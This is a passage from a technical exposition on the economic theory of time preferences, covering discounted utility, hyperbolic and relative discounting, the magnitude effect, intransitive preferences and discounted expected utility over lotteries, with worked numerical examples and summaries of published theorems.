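Each reward in this example is discounted at a constant rate. The preference changes because the $100 loses half of its remaining value every 1.4 years, whereas the $200 takes 2.1 years to do so. Given enough extra delay, the more slowly discounted reward is always preferred. A static reversal is therefore evidence against stationarity, but it does not prove that discounting is hyperbolic, or even that discounted utility with a discount function that depends on time alone can represent the preferences.

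In *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, Ok and Masatlioglu (2003) similarly consider it premature to conclude from reversals that people discount hyperbolically, because models without transitive preferences predict the same reversals. The person above has fully transitive preferences, so giving up transitivity is not the only alternative to hyperbolic discounting.

The example also shows that the link between decreasing impatience and a convex logarithm of D depends on discounted utility, which Anchugina and colleagues assume throughout. The person in it has strictly decreasing impatience for every pair of rewards, yet the logarithm of the discount factor for each amount is a straight line.

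### Gains and losses

Amounts from zero up contain only gains. If the outcomes include losses, even the Thomsen condition is not enough to give one discount function.

Suppose a person discounts gains by 1/(1 + t) and losses by e^(−t/10), with t in years and linear utility. The person prefers gains sooner and losses later. The outcomes are all amounts of money, positive and negative, so the space is connected, and zero is neutral. The Thomsen condition holds among gains, because a product formula represents preferences among them, and it holds among losses for the same reason. It never applies to a gain and a loss together, because its premises are indifferences and the person is never indifferent between a gain and a loss.

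No single D fits both halves. For gains:

- $100 now is as good as $200 in year 1, so D(1) = u(100)/u(200).
- $100 in year 1 is as good as $200 in year 3, so D(3)/D(1) = u(100)/u(200).

Together these give D(3) = D(1)². For losses, paying $100 now is as bad as paying $110.52 in a year, and this remains true if we delay both payments by one or two years. So D(1) = D(2)/D(1) = D(3)/D(2), which gives D(3) = D(1)³. The two results agree only if D(1) = 1, which would mean that a year's delay makes no difference.

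This happens because every gain, however distant, is better than the neutral outcome, and every loss, however distant, is worse. So no delay makes a person indifferent between a gain and a loss, and choices between dated outcomes cannot link how a person discounts gains to how they discount losses.

A single discount function can represent the preferences of a person who discounts losses more slowly than gains. Suppose the discount function for losses is 1/√(1 + t) instead. A loss of x dollars at date t then has value −x/√(1 + t). Squaring the size of this value and keeping the minus sign preserves the ranking and gives −x²/(1 + t). Gains and losses now share the discount function 1/(1 + t), with utility x for gains and −x² for losses. In general, a single discount function works for both exactly when the one for losses is a positive power of the one for gains.

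Any exponential discount function is a power of any other, so one discount function is enough for a person who satisfies stationarity for both gains and losses. Experimenters find that people discount losses less than gains, but al-Nowaihi and Dhami can still use one discount function because they attribute the difference to the utility function, as Loewenstein and Prelec did. This works if one of the discount functions for gains and losses is a power of the other, but not if one is hyperbolic and the other is exponential.

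The extra condition needed is that gains and losses always give the same midpoints between dates. The example violates it, because the midpoint of years 0 and 3 is year 1 when measured with gains and year 1.5 when measured with losses. If gains and losses did always give the same midpoints, and the Thomsen condition held for each, a single D would fit both.

### What connectedness adds

When there are only a few possible prizes, there may be no immediate prize exactly as good as a given delayed one. The number of prizes can then affect whether a product formula still represents the preferences.

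Suppose the prizes are nothing, a pen and a book, the book is better than the pen, and dates vary continuously. If a delayed book eventually becomes worse than an immediate pen, a product formula always fits. If a pen now is as good as a book in three weeks, we can give the book twice the utility of the pen and let D fall from 1 to 0.5 over those three weeks along any continuous curve. The person's later indifferences between pens and books then determine the rest of D, because whenever a pen on one date is as good as a book on a later one, D must halve between the two dates.

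Adding a bicycle can make this impossible, even if the person satisfies the Thomsen condition. Suppose that:

- A pen in week t is always as good as a book in week t + 1.
- A book in week t is as good as a bicycle in week t + 2 + 0.1 sin(2πt). The extra wait is about two weeks, but it varies slightly with the day of the week.

The Thomsen condition holds because the variation repeats every week and moving from the pen to the book shifts the date by exactly a week. It therefore makes no difference which step comes first. A product formula would still produce a contradiction:

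1. The indifferences between pens and books mean that D falls by the same factor, say ρ, over every week. Over any two weeks it falls by ρ².
2. A book now is as good as a bicycle in week 2, so u(book)/u(bicycle) = D(2)/D(0) = ρ².
3. A book in week 0.25 is as good as a bicycle in week 2.35, so the same ratio equals D(2.35)/D(0.25).
4. D(2.25)/D(0.25) is already ρ², and D falls further between weeks 2.25 and 2.35. So the ratio in step 3 is less than ρ².

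Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem would rule this out if the outcomes formed a continuous range. Connectedness therefore provides both present equivalents and enough indifferences for the Thomsen condition to constrain the whole preference, whereas with three prizes the condition allows small irregularities.

### What the neutral outcome adds

Without a neutral outcome, a delayed reward may be worse than every immediate outcome, even in a connected space. Suppose the prizes run from $50 to $100. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 values $60 in four weeks at $30 now, but no immediate prize is that small. The formula x/(1 + 0.25t) still represents this person's preferences.

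In other cases, the date of the worst outcome matters. Suppose someone pays a lawyer $1,000 a week until a dispute ends, and values a settlement of x thousand dollars in week t at x − t. Settling for nothing in five weeks is worse than settling for nothing today, so zero is not neutral. A $1,000 settlement in week 5 leaves the person $4,000 worse off, which is worse than any immediate settlement. But e^(x − t) ranks settlements the same way and equals e^(−t) × e^x, which is exponential discounted utility with u(0) = 1.

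So the product formula does not require a neutral outcome. Manzini and Mariotti include zero only for simplicity, and note that Fishburn and Rubinstein did not require it to be an outcome. Bleichrodt and colleagues likewise say that their results on time hold without zero, provided the utilities of the remaining outcomes extend down to zero.

If there is a neutral outcome, its utility under a product formula must be zero. Indifference between (0, t) and (0, s) means that D(t)u(0) = D(s)u(0), and since D(t) and D(s) differ, u(0) = 0. The neutral outcome therefore marks the boundary between gains and losses. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami suggest that the reference point for gains and losses might be the status quo, a legal entitlement or what the person expected to get, so the neutral outcome need not be "no money".

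Some formulas do not allow a neutral outcome. Ok and Masatlioglu compare dated outcomes by adding a term φ that depends on the two dates, so that (x, t) is at least as good as (y, s) when U(x) ≥ U(y) + φ(s, t). A neutral outcome is equally good at every date, so setting both x and y to it would make φ zero everywhere, and the person would be indifferent to the timing of every outcome. Ok and Masatlioglu also assume a strong form of continuity that rules out a best or worst outcome, so their theorem covers amounts strictly between 0 and 1 but not the same range with 0 included.

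### Outcomes other than money

Outcomes can also be states of health or bundles of goods, and the argument for present equivalents still applies as long as the outcome space is connected. But a present equivalent is itself an outcome, so we must assign it a number before using it in a formula.

If a connected outcome space has a countable dense subset, every continuous ranking of outcomes at a single date has a continuous utility function. A countable dense subset is a list of outcomes, possibly infinite, that includes outcomes as close as we like to any outcome in the space. For sums of money, the amounts that can be written as fractions form such a list.

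Dated outcomes don't need this assumption if dates vary continuously and any reward, put off long enough, becomes worse than any smaller immediate reward. Waiting times can then serve as utilities. For example, we can score rewards by comparing them with a week's holiday now. A better reward's score is the delay that makes it exactly as good as the holiday. A worse reward's score is minus the delay that makes the holiday exactly as good as that reward now. These scores rank all the rewards correctly, so no dense list is needed.

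If dates come only in whole years, this method fails, and there may be no utility function. Suppose each reward is a sum of money and a bottle of wine graded from 0 to 1. A person compares the sums first and uses the grades only to break ties. Each year of delay halves the value of the sum and leaves the grade unchanged. If closeness between outcomes is defined by the person's ranking, the outcomes, together with a neutral "nothing" ranked lowest, form a connected space. The preferences satisfy the first four axioms and even stationarity.

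But no utility function can represent these preferences. Each sum of money would need its own interval of numbers, running from the utility of that sum with the worst wine to its utility with the best. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a rational number that no other interval contains. That is impossible, because there are more sums of money than rational numbers. If dates are continuous, the preferences also violate continuity. As the delay to a larger sum grows, that sum goes from better to worse than a smaller immediate one without ever being exactly as good, unless the two come with the same grade of wine.

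Theorems for general spaces therefore often include the assumption. Dubra's *A theory of time preferences over risky outcomes* (2009) proves two representation theorems for compact, separable and connected outcome spaces, which may consist of lotteries. A separable space has a countable dense subset, and on a compact space every continuous preference has a best and a worst outcome.

### What different authors assume

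| Authors | Outcomes | Neutral outcome | Further assumption | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishburn and Rubinstein, as Manzini and Mariotti present them | Gains from zero up | Yes | Thomsen condition | D(t)u(x) |
| Bleichrodt and colleagues | Gains from zero up | Yes, but not essential | Hexagon condition | D(t)u(x) |
| Anchugina and colleagues | Gains from zero up | Yes | The formula itself | D(t)u(x) |
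| Ericson and Noor | Gains from zero to a maximum | Yes | Every reward fades to nothing | D(x, t)u(x) |
| al-Nowaihi and Dhami | Bundles of goods, gains and losses | Yes, as an axiom | Present equivalents, as an axiom | D(t)u(x), for a fixed date of choice and certain rewards |
| Ok and Masatlioglu | Any space with distances | Excluded | Separate terms for outcomes and dates | U(x) against U(y) + φ(s, t) |

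al-Nowaihi and Dhami list present equivalents as an axiom because none of their other axioms requires preferences to be continuous in outcomes, so connectedness alone cannot supply them. They prove that their discounted utility formula satisfies their seven axioms, but do not claim the converse. The preference V shows that the converse is false. If we treat losses as mirror images of gains and multiply each value by the probability of receiving the reward, V satisfies all seven.

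The assumptions are different when people choose between streams, which give an outcome at every date. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, derive exponential discounting for any connected outcome space with a countable dense subset, and suggest a set of health states as an example. They need no neutral outcome, since adding a constant to the utility function changes no choice between endless streams. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, lets the outcomes be any set, because time is continuous and how long a stream provides an outcome can be adjusted, as the amount is for dated rewards.

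Researchers who study dated outcomes agree on the mathematics but differ on how reasonable it is to assume that people value time and outcome separately. Those who assume unit invariance are already committed to this assumption. Ericson and Noor like its simplicity, and note that experimenters rely on it whenever they use choices about small sums to predict decisions such as saving for retirement. But when Ericson and Noor tested it on the choices of 40 Americans, they rejected it for 68 percent of them.

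## Discounting that depends on the reward, and preferences that cycle

The formula D(t)u(x) gives every reward that arrives on a given date the same weight, and it can represent only transitive preferences. Experimenters have found evidence that people violate both conditions. Some theorists have responded by letting the weight depend on the reward, and others by letting preferences cycle.

### The magnitude effect

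People usually discount large sums less than small ones, a pattern known as the magnitude effect. Ok and Masatlioglu report that, in one set of questions from Thaler's 1981 study, people were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. If utility is linear, a one-year delay reduces the value of the $60 by three quarters but the value of the $4,000 by only a quarter.

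A single discount function can still fit both answers if utility is curved. Suppose D(1) = 0.9 and the person has these utilities:

| Amount | $0 | $15 | $60 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 27 | 30 | 90 | 100 |

Since 0.9 × 30 = 27 and 0.9 × 100 = 90, this person gives Thaler's answers. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, as economists usually assume, and zero is a neutral outcome. The same method works for any magnitude effect measured over a single length of delay. If we know the present value of every amount a year away, we can build a utility function that fits, as in the earlier proof for whole-period dates.

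Ok and Masatlioglu fit the same two answers with a yearly weight of 0.95 and u(x) = x^0.42 + 45.9. They use this fit to show that even exponential discounting is consistent with the magnitude effect. But their function gives $0 a utility of 45.9 instead of 0, so getting $0 now is as good as getting about $8 in a year.

Curvature strong enough to explain the magnitude effect also implies odd choices. If the person in the table discounts by 10 percent every year, they prefer $15 now to $4,000 in thirteen years. If they value gambles with the same utilities, they also prefer a certain $15 to a one in four chance of $4,000. Noor (2022) uses a calibration theorem to argue against curvature as the explanation. Such a theorem shows what ordinary choices imply about extreme ones.

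A 1988 finding by Loewenstein adds to the difficulty. People who valued a video recorder at about $270 would pay $54 to get it now instead of in a year, but they asked for $126 to wait a year for it. With linear utility, the first answer means that $270 keeps 80 percent of its value over the year, and the second that $396 keeps only 68 percent. Ok and Masatlioglu show that a curved utility function can account for this too. But here the larger sum loses a larger share of its value, the reverse of the magnitude effect. One utility function could fit both this finding and the magnitude effect only if its curvature changed back and forth as the amounts rose.

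An experimenter needs choices over at least two lengths of wait to refute the product formula. In the previous section, for example, choices over one-year and four-year waits revealed that the person with V(x, t) = x·e^(−t/(1 + x)) violates it.

Another approach is to measure utility separately through gambles, but this assumes that people use the same utilities for gambles and for delays. Risk and time preferences may also interact. Somasundaram and Eli (2022), in *Risk and time preferences interaction*, found that people barely respond to delay when a gain is unlikely and respond more as the gain becomes more likely. Models that allow for this interaction and for the magnitude effect fitted their data better.

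### Recovering the discount function from delays

Ericson and Noor avoid measuring utility by using delay functions. Suppose $100 is the largest reward, and let Φ(x, t) be the date at which it is exactly as good as x at date t. In their general formula D(x, t)u(x):

1. Since x now is as good as $100 at date Φ(x, 0), u(x) = D(100, Φ(x, 0))u(100).
2. Since x at date t is as good as $100 at date Φ(x, t), D(x, t)u(x) = D(100, Φ(x, t))u(100).
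3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives D(x, t) = D(100, Φ(x, t))/D(100, Φ(x, 0)).

Delaying x by t therefore removes the same share of its value as delaying the $100 from date Φ(x, 0) to date Φ(x, t). Once we choose how the value of the $100 falls with delay, the person's answers determine the discount function and the utility of every smaller reward.

Any discount function for the $100 that falls continuously from one towards zero can fit the same choices. For the person with the preference V, $60.65 now is as good as $100 in one year, and $60.65 in one year is as good as $100 in 2.245 years. If the $100 loses value exponentially at a continuous rate of 50 percent a year, the $60.65 keeps 54 percent of its value over the first year. If the $100 instead follows the hyperbola 1/(1 + t), the $60.65 keeps 2/3.245, or 62 percent. The product formula holds if, for some choice of discount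 function for the $100, every smaller reward has that same function.

Ericson and Noor also study discount functions of the form e^(−a(x)g(t)), in which a(x) sets how fast reward x loses value and g(t) is a measure of time that is the same for all rewards. In this family, larger rewards can never lose value faster than smaller ones. If $100 lost value faster than $50, the person would prefer $50 to $100 when both arrive on the same, sufficiently distant date.

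Ericson and Noor recruited 100 American adults for their experiment. Each person completed 30 lists of choices between a smaller sum, from $50 to $90, and $100 at various later dates. The smaller sum was available between that day and 24 weeks later. The point in each list at which a person stopped waiting for the $100 gave one value of Φ. They dropped 26 people whose choices had no single switching point, and another 34 who on at least one list chose the $100 even at the longest delay.

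When they assumed the product formula with a hyperbolic discount function, the remaining 40 people had a median k of nearly zero, so more than half looked like exponential discounters. Testing the formula itself on this group produced the 68 percent rejection rate given earlier. Removing every choice with an immediate payment barely changed that rate, so a special weight on the present does not explain the rejections.

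The experiment gives better evidence of how common the violations are than of how large they are. When Ericson and Noor let the discount rate depend on the amount, the rate for $50 was on average 36 percent higher than the rate for $100, but for the median person it was only 5 percent higher. The group also excludes the most patient people, whose answers could not reveal the shape of their discounting.

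### A discount function chosen at a cost

In *Optimal Discounting*, Noor and Takeoka (2021) model people as caring more about larger future rewards because these are worth the mental effort of caring. They treat a person as a series of selves, one for each date. The present self can empathise with a future self by imagining itself in that self's place, but this takes effort, and more of it the further away that self is in time.

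The present self chooses the weight d for date t that maximises d·u(x) minus the cost of d, then values the reward at d·u(x). The cost affects only the choice of weight, because the person has already borne it by the time they compare the options.

Suppose utility is the amount in hundreds of dollars, and that a weight of d costs 2d² for a reward one year away and 4d² for a reward two years away. For a reward one year away, the best weight is u(x)/4:

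- $100 in a year gets a weight of 0.25, so it is worth $25 now.
- $200 in a year gets a weight of 0.5, so it is worth $100 now.

The same person shows static reversals. They take $100 now over $190 in a year, because the delayed $190 is worth about $90 to them today. If we put both rewards off by a year, the $100 is worth $25 today and the $190 is worth about $45, so they prefer the $190.

Noor and Takeoka prove that this model fits exactly the preferences over streams of outcomes that can be represented by summing D(x, t)u(x), where the weight D(x, t) never falls as the reward x grows. We therefore cannot tell from choices that a person is weighing the cost of empathy. They mention attention and salience as other interpretations of the same formula. They prefer empathy partly because multiple selves are already a common way to think about discounting, and they cite experiments in which people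 saved more after visualising their future selves.

The neutral outcome matters more here than in discounted utility. If an outcome has negative utility, any costly empathy makes the present self worse off, so the present self gives the outcome the lowest weight available. The zero point of utility therefore affects how much a person discounts, and moving it changes the predicted choices. Noor and Takeoka assume that receiving nothing has zero utility and that every other outcome is better.

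### Preferences that run in a circle

All the formulas so far assign each dated outcome a value, so they can represent only transitive preferences. Ok and Masatlioglu describe a person who prefers:

- $100 today to $250 in two weeks,
- $250 in two weeks to $200 next week,
- $200 next week to $100 today.

No formula V(x, t) can represent these preferences, because the value of the $100 would have to exceed itself. Yet each choice is easy to understand. This person will wait from today to next week for an extra $100, and from next week to the week after for an extra $50, but won't wait the full two weeks for an extra $150.

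Ok and Masatlioglu cite an experiment by Roelofsma and Read (2000) as "quite convincing" evidence that people's time preferences can be intransitive, and say that almost no other studies address the question. They allow cycles only when the options fall on at least three dates. They count it as irrational, for example, to prefer $100 today to $250 next week, $250 next week to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today, because the passage of time cannot explain this two-date cycle.

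### Relative discounting

To represent such cycles, Ok and Masatlioglu discount each reward relative to the date of the reward it competes with. In their formula, mentioned in the previous section, (x, t) is at least as good as (y, s) when

U(x) ≥ U(y) + φ(s, t).

Here φ(s, t) is the adjustment for receiving y at date s instead of date t. It is zero when the dates are the same and never positive when s is later. Swapping the dates changes only its sign. If we write u(x) = e^U(x) and R(s, t) = e^φ(s, t), the condition becomes u(x) ≥ R(s, t)u(y). When s is later, R(s, t) is the share of y's value that remains after the delay from t to s.

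With linear u, the cycle above arises if a reward keeps 90 percent of its value over any one-week gap and 35 percent over a two-week gap. The $250 is worth $87.50 when compared with $100 today, but $225 when compared with $200 next week. The $200 is worth $180 when compared with $100 today.

Different choices of R give the familiar models, as well as some new ones:

| Preference | R(s, t) when s is later than t | Transitive |
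|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ^(s − t) | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | (1 + kt)/(1 + ks) | Yes |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | βδ^s if t = 0, otherwise δ^(s − t) | Yes |
| Subadditive | F(s − t), with F(a + b) greater than F(a)F(b) | No |
| Similarity-based | 1 if the dates look alike, otherwise e^(f(s) − f(t)), where f falls over time | Not in general |

The preferences are transitive exactly when R(r, t) = R(r, s)R(s, t) for all dates. If they are, let D(t) = R(t, 0). Then R(s, 0) = R(s, t)R(t, 0), so R(s, t) = D(s)/D(t). The condition for preferring x becomes D(t)u(x) ≥ D(s)u(y), so relative discounting with transitive preferences is discounted utility.

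Stationarity means that R depends only on the gap between the dates. Together with transitivity, it gives R(a + b) = R(a)R(b), so discounting is exponential. Without transitivity, a person can satisfy stationarity and still not discount exponentially. The person in the cycle is an example, because they treat every one-week gap alike and every two-week gap alike.

Subadditive discounting produces cycles in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, a reward keeps 50 percent of its value over any eight months and 30 percent over any sixteen. The person prefers $350 in sixteen months to $100 now, and $100 now to $190 in eight months. But they prefer $190 in eight months to $350 in sixteen, because the eight-month gap reduces the value of the $350 to $175. Ok and Masatlioglu's 2003 paper states subadditivity the other way round, as more discounting over the whole period than over its parts.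 Read found the reverse in experiments, but the formula can represent both.

Similarity produces static reversals as well as cycles. Suppose U(x) = ln x and f(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in weeks. Two dates look alike when their values of f differ by at most 0.2. The values for today and next week differ by 0.5, so the person discounts the $110 and takes $100 today. Weeks 10 and 11 look alike, so the person ignores the wait and chooses the $110. Rubinstein's procedure also ignores differences between amounts that look alike. Ok and Masatlioglu's model can include this step if amounts look alike only when their utilities differ by less than the values of f for any two dissimilar dates, because the wait then decides the choice anyway.

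Relative discounting does not require transitivity, but it still requires time and outcome to separate. Ok and Masatlioglu need a condition related to Thomsen's. Suppose $10 now is as good as $20 tomorrow, and $30 now is as good as $70 tomorrow. If $20 now is as good as $70 in three weeks, then $10 now must be as good as $30 in three weeks. People who discount larger rewards less generally violate this condition, unless the curvature of utility accounts for the difference. D(x, t)u(x) requires transitivity but not separability, and D(t)u(x) requires both.

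Some preferences fit neither approach. Cubitt, McDonald and Read (2017) found that people are much more averse to delay when the options are of the same type, such as apples now or apples later, than when the types differ, such as a car now or a holiday later. A weight that depends only on the two dates cannot reflect this difference.

Manzini and Mariotti drop transitivity even for rewards on the same date. In their model, a person prefers (x, t) to (y, s) only if δ^t u(x) exceeds δ^s u(y) by more than a threshold σ. Suppose utility is linear, δ = 0.9 per week and σ = 0.5. The person clearly prefers $100 now, worth 100, to $110 next week, worth 99. If both rewards are delayed by ten weeks, the difference shrinks to 0.35, below the threshold. The person then has no clear preference, and may choose the $110 when breaking the tie. So an exponential discounter with a threshold can appear to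 reverse their preference. On a single date, this person has no clear preference between $100 and $100.40, or between $100.40 and $100.80, but prefers $100.80 to $100.

### Plans and bargains when preferences cycle

A person whose preferences cycle can still make a consistent plan. Suppose the person in the cycle above can take $100 today, $200 next week or $250 in two weeks, and expects to have the same preferences over gaps in time next week as they have today. Next week they will pass up the $200, because the $250 will be worth $225 to them. If they wait today, they will therefore end up with the $250, which is worth only $87.50 to them today, so they take the $100. Ok and Masatlioglu prove that a consistent plan always exists for people who meet their axioms, provided the rewards on offer stay within bounds. If there is more than one such plan, a person who foresees their own later choices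 is indifferent between them today.

They also apply relative discounting to a bargaining game in which two people with the same preferences take turns proposing how to divide a cake. If both foresee their later choices, there is one equilibrium, and it depends only on how much they discount the wait from now to the next round. With U(x) = ln x and a weight of 0.9 for that wait, the first proposer gets 1/1.9, or about 53 percent, and the other accepts immediately. Two exponential discounters with δ = 0.9 would reach the same deal.

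This result no longer holds when the weight depends on the reward. Noor finds that there may be equilibria in which the first proposer gets the smaller share despite also being more patient. One explanation is that someone who expects a large share has more to gain by waiting and so discounts it less, which strengthens their position.

### Which outcome spaces these theorems cover

Ok and Masatlioglu's main theorem requires dates in whole periods and a connected outcome space with a countable dense subset. It also requires that no two different outcomes on the same date be equally good, which suits sums of money but not bundles of goods. Their second theorem covers bundles with a positive amount of every good. They left open whether the result holds for every connected space with a countable dense subset.

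Their 2003 paper assumes a strong form of continuity that rules out a best or worst outcome. Every range of outcomes around a given outcome, however small, must contain a better one and a worse one. The utilities U(x) then take every real value, so a better outcome can always make up for the value lost through delay.

Ok and Masatlioglu can still add a zero payoff afterwards, as a separate outcome that is equally good on every date and worse than everything else. They set U(0) = −∞. Adding φ to minus infinity changes nothing, so including the zero payoff does not force φ to be zero. With u = e^U, the zero payoff has a utility of zero, as in the product formula. Connectedness and the other axioms yield the formula for positive amounts, and a further assumption extends it to the zero payoff.

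The published version, Ok and Masatlioglu's *A Theory of (Relative) Discounting*, covers the same range of models. Dubra describes its outcomes as Euclidean bundles, meaning lists of amounts of goods. Dubra's own theorems, for compact spaces, allow the best and worst outcomes that the 2003 paper excludes.

These theorems also cover lotteries, which matters when there are only a few prizes. A pen, a book and a bicycle do not form a connected space, but the lotteries over them do, because any lottery can be turned into any other by gradually changing the probabilities.

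## Discounted expected utility for lotteries

A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. Expected utility theory, the standard model of choice between lotteries, values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people choose this way if their preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy the independence axiom. Independence means that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a mix of p and a third lottery r to a mix of q and r with the same probabilities.

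Discounted expected utility values a lottery over dated outcomes at the probability-weighted average of D(t)u(x). Choices between lotteries determine the utilities D(t)u(x) except for their zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures. Choices between dated outcomes that are certain determine less, because raising D and u to the same positive power leaves those choices unchanged. Choices between lotteries therefore give more information about discounting.

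### Lotteries that mix dates

The prizes in a lottery can arrive on different dates, as in an even chance of $100 now or $50 in week 4. Three assumptions about such lotteries are enough for discounted expected utility:

- The person ranks them by expected utility.
- The person has the same risk attitudes at every date. If they prefer one lottery to another when both pay now, they also prefer it when both pay on any other date.
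- There is a neutral outcome, 0, whose date makes no difference.

The derivation takes four steps:

1. By the first assumption, each dated outcome has a utility v(x, t), and the person ranks lotteries by the average of v.
2. Consider only lotteries that pay at date t. The function v(x, t) is a utility function for these, and v(x, 0) is one for lotteries that pay now. By the second assumption, both functions describe the same preferences, so they differ only in their zero and unit. If we write u(x) for v(x, 0), then v(x, t) = D(t)u(x) + a(t), with D(t) positive.
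3. Set the zero of the scale so that u(0) = 0. Then v(0, t) = a(t).
4. Since the outcome 0 is equally good at every date, a(t) = v(0, t) = v(0, 0) = 0. This leaves v(x, t) = D(t)u(x).

Pan (2022), in *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries*, notes that Fishburn and Rubinstein had already derived the formula with the extra term by assuming "utility independence". The neutral outcome removes this term. In the earlier example, a person who pays a lawyer $1,000 a week values a settlement of x thousand dollars in week t at x − t. If they rank lotteries over settlements by the average of x − t, they meet the first two assumptions, with D(t) = 1 and a(t) = −t. They have no neutral outcome, and discounted expected utility cannot represent their preferences over lotteries, although e^(−t) × e^x represents their preferences over settlements that involve no risk.

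The derivation does not restrict the shape of D. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 per week meets all three assumptions if they rank lotteries by the average of x/(1 + 0.25t), so discounted expected utility can represent static reversals.

The derivation also doesn't need a connected outcome space. If the only prizes are a pen, a book and a bicycle, D(t) is the probability of getting a book now that is as good as a certain book at date t. The same probability must hold for the pen and the bicycle. In the previous example with these three prizes, the wait that made a bicycle as good as a book varied with the day of the week, and no product formula fitted. If that person ranks lotteries by expected utility, their risk attitudes must change from one date to another.

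Choices between lotteries can distinguish discount functions that choices between certain outcomes cannot. For someone with D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.25t), $100 in week 4 is as good as a 50% chance of $100 now. For someone whose discount function and utilities are both the squares of the first person's, it is only as good as a 25% chance. Webb (2023) makes the corresponding point about exponential discounting in *Dynamic preference foundations of expected exponentially-discounted utility*. Lotteries determine the discount factor uniquely, so two people's factors can be meaningfully compared.

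Preferences over lotteries also link the discounting of gains to the discounting of losses. The person from the earlier example, who discounts gains by 1/(1 + t) and losses by e^(−t/10), accepts an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 if it pays now, because its expected value is $25. If it pays in a year, they refuse, because the possible gain contributes $37.50 and the possible loss −$45.24. The second assumption rules out this change in preference, so the three assumptions give a single D for gains and losses.

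### Lotteries that pay on a single date

Often all the prizes in a lottery arrive together, like those of a raffle that pays in week 4. An option is then a lottery with a date attached, and Dubra's theorems can also be applied to risky outcomes in this form. Expected utility applies to comparisons between lotteries on the same date but does not apply to comparisons across dates, because no single lottery has prizes on different dates.

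Suppose a person has the same risk attitudes at every date, and let m be a lottery's expected utility, with u(0) = 0. Between two lotteries on the same date, the person prefers the one with the higher m. They could still value a lottery at date t by m·e^(−t/(1 + m)), the earlier counterexample with expected utility in place of money. This value rises with m at every date, so it ranks same-date lotteries by expected utility. It is zero at every date when m is zero, so there is a neutral outcome.

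This person does not maximise discounted expected utility. With linear utility in hundreds of dollars and t in years, they are indifferent between $60.65 now and $100 in a year. If we halve the chance of each payment, the expected utilities fall to 0.303 and 0.5. The first lottery pays now, so it is worth 0.303. The second is worth 0.5 × e^(−1/1.5) = 0.257, so the person prefers the first. Under discounted expected utility, halving both chances would halve both values and leave the person indifferent.

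Adding the Thomsen condition would not solve the problem. Suppose a person values a lottery at (m + m²)/(1 + 0.25t), where m is its average payoff in hundreds of dollars and t is the delay in weeks. Their choices between certain rewards fit a product formula with utility x + x² for a payoff x, and they rank lotteries on a single date by the average of x. They are indifferent between $61.80 now and $100 in week 4, but they value an even chance of the first at 0.404 and an even chance of the second at only 0.375. So the utility function that fits their choices over time, x + x², differs from the one that fits their choices between lotteries on a single date, which is linear in x. Webb cites the same gap as the reason one cannot get discounted expected utility by combining axioms for risk with axioms for time.

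The missing condition concerns mixtures with the neutral outcome, in which the person gets nothing. If lottery p at date t is as good as lottery q at date s, then for any chance c, a chance c of p at date t and otherwise nothing must be as good as a chance c of q at date s and otherwise nothing. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami define a similar condition, which they call probability independence.

With this condition, discounted expected utility follows for gains, given continuity and impatience:

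1. $100 at date t is worse than $100 now but better than nothing. As the chance of $100 now rises from 0 to 1, it must pass through a chance that is exactly as good as a certain $100 at date t. Call this chance D(t).
2. Take any lottery q that is no better than $100 on the same date, and let c be its expected utility divided by u(100). On every date, q is as good as a chance c of $100.
3. By the mixing condition, a chance c of $100 at date t is as good as a chance c × D(t) of $100 now. This immediate lottery has expected utility c × D(t) × u(100), which is D(t) times the expected utility of q.
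4. If q is better than $100, then $100 is as good as some chance of q. Let μ be the chance of q now that is as good as q at date t. Mixing both with nothing, we find that $100 at date t is as good as a chance μ of $100 now. So μ is D(t), and step 3's result holds for q too.
5. Every lottery at date t is therefore as good as an immediate lottery with D(t) times its expected utility, and the person ranks immediate lotteries by expected utility.

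The proof uses probabilities to fill the gaps between prizes, so the outcome space again need not be connected. But it does not link gains to losses. A person could discount lotteries with positive expected utility by one function and those with negative expected utility by another, and still satisfy every condition, because the ranking on a single date depends only on m. Ruling this out requires either a further axiom or lotteries that mix dates.

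### Preferences as dates pass and chances resolve

Webb derives expected utility from how a person chooses at different moments. Each lottery pays once, but its possible payments may fall on different dates. As time passes without a payment, the person updates the chances. For example, a lottery with equal chances of £10 at date 1, £20 at date 2 and £30 at date 3 becomes an even chance of £20 or £30 for someone who reaches date 2 without a payment.

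Two axioms give expected utility with values that depend on the outcome and its delay:

- Foregone-risk independence: at any moment, the person ranks two lotteries as they would rank what remains of them after updating.
- Strong time invariance: if two lotteries share some possible payments, the ranking stays the same when the moment of choice and all the other payments move later by the same amount.

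Webb illustrates the first with a business owner who can order stock from a supplier that delivers on Tuesday or Friday, with equal chances. If nothing has come by the end of Tuesday, the owner should treat the order as a certain Friday delivery, because the chance of a Tuesday delivery no longer matters. The owner could then switch to a cheaper supplier who delivers on Thursday. Webb restricts the argument to single outcomes, because in a stream of outcomes the earlier ones did happen and the person may remember them.

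The axioms imply independence. Suppose p and q pay now or in week 2, r pays in week 1, and a person prefers a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r. By strong time invariance, this preference still holds if we move the moment of choice and the payments of p and q two weeks later but leave r in week 1. In week 2, r's date has passed without a payment, so the person is choosing between p and q, each delayed by two weeks. Moving everything two weeks earlier shows that the person prefers p to q today. The same steps in reverse show that a preference for p over q still holds when each is mixed with r.

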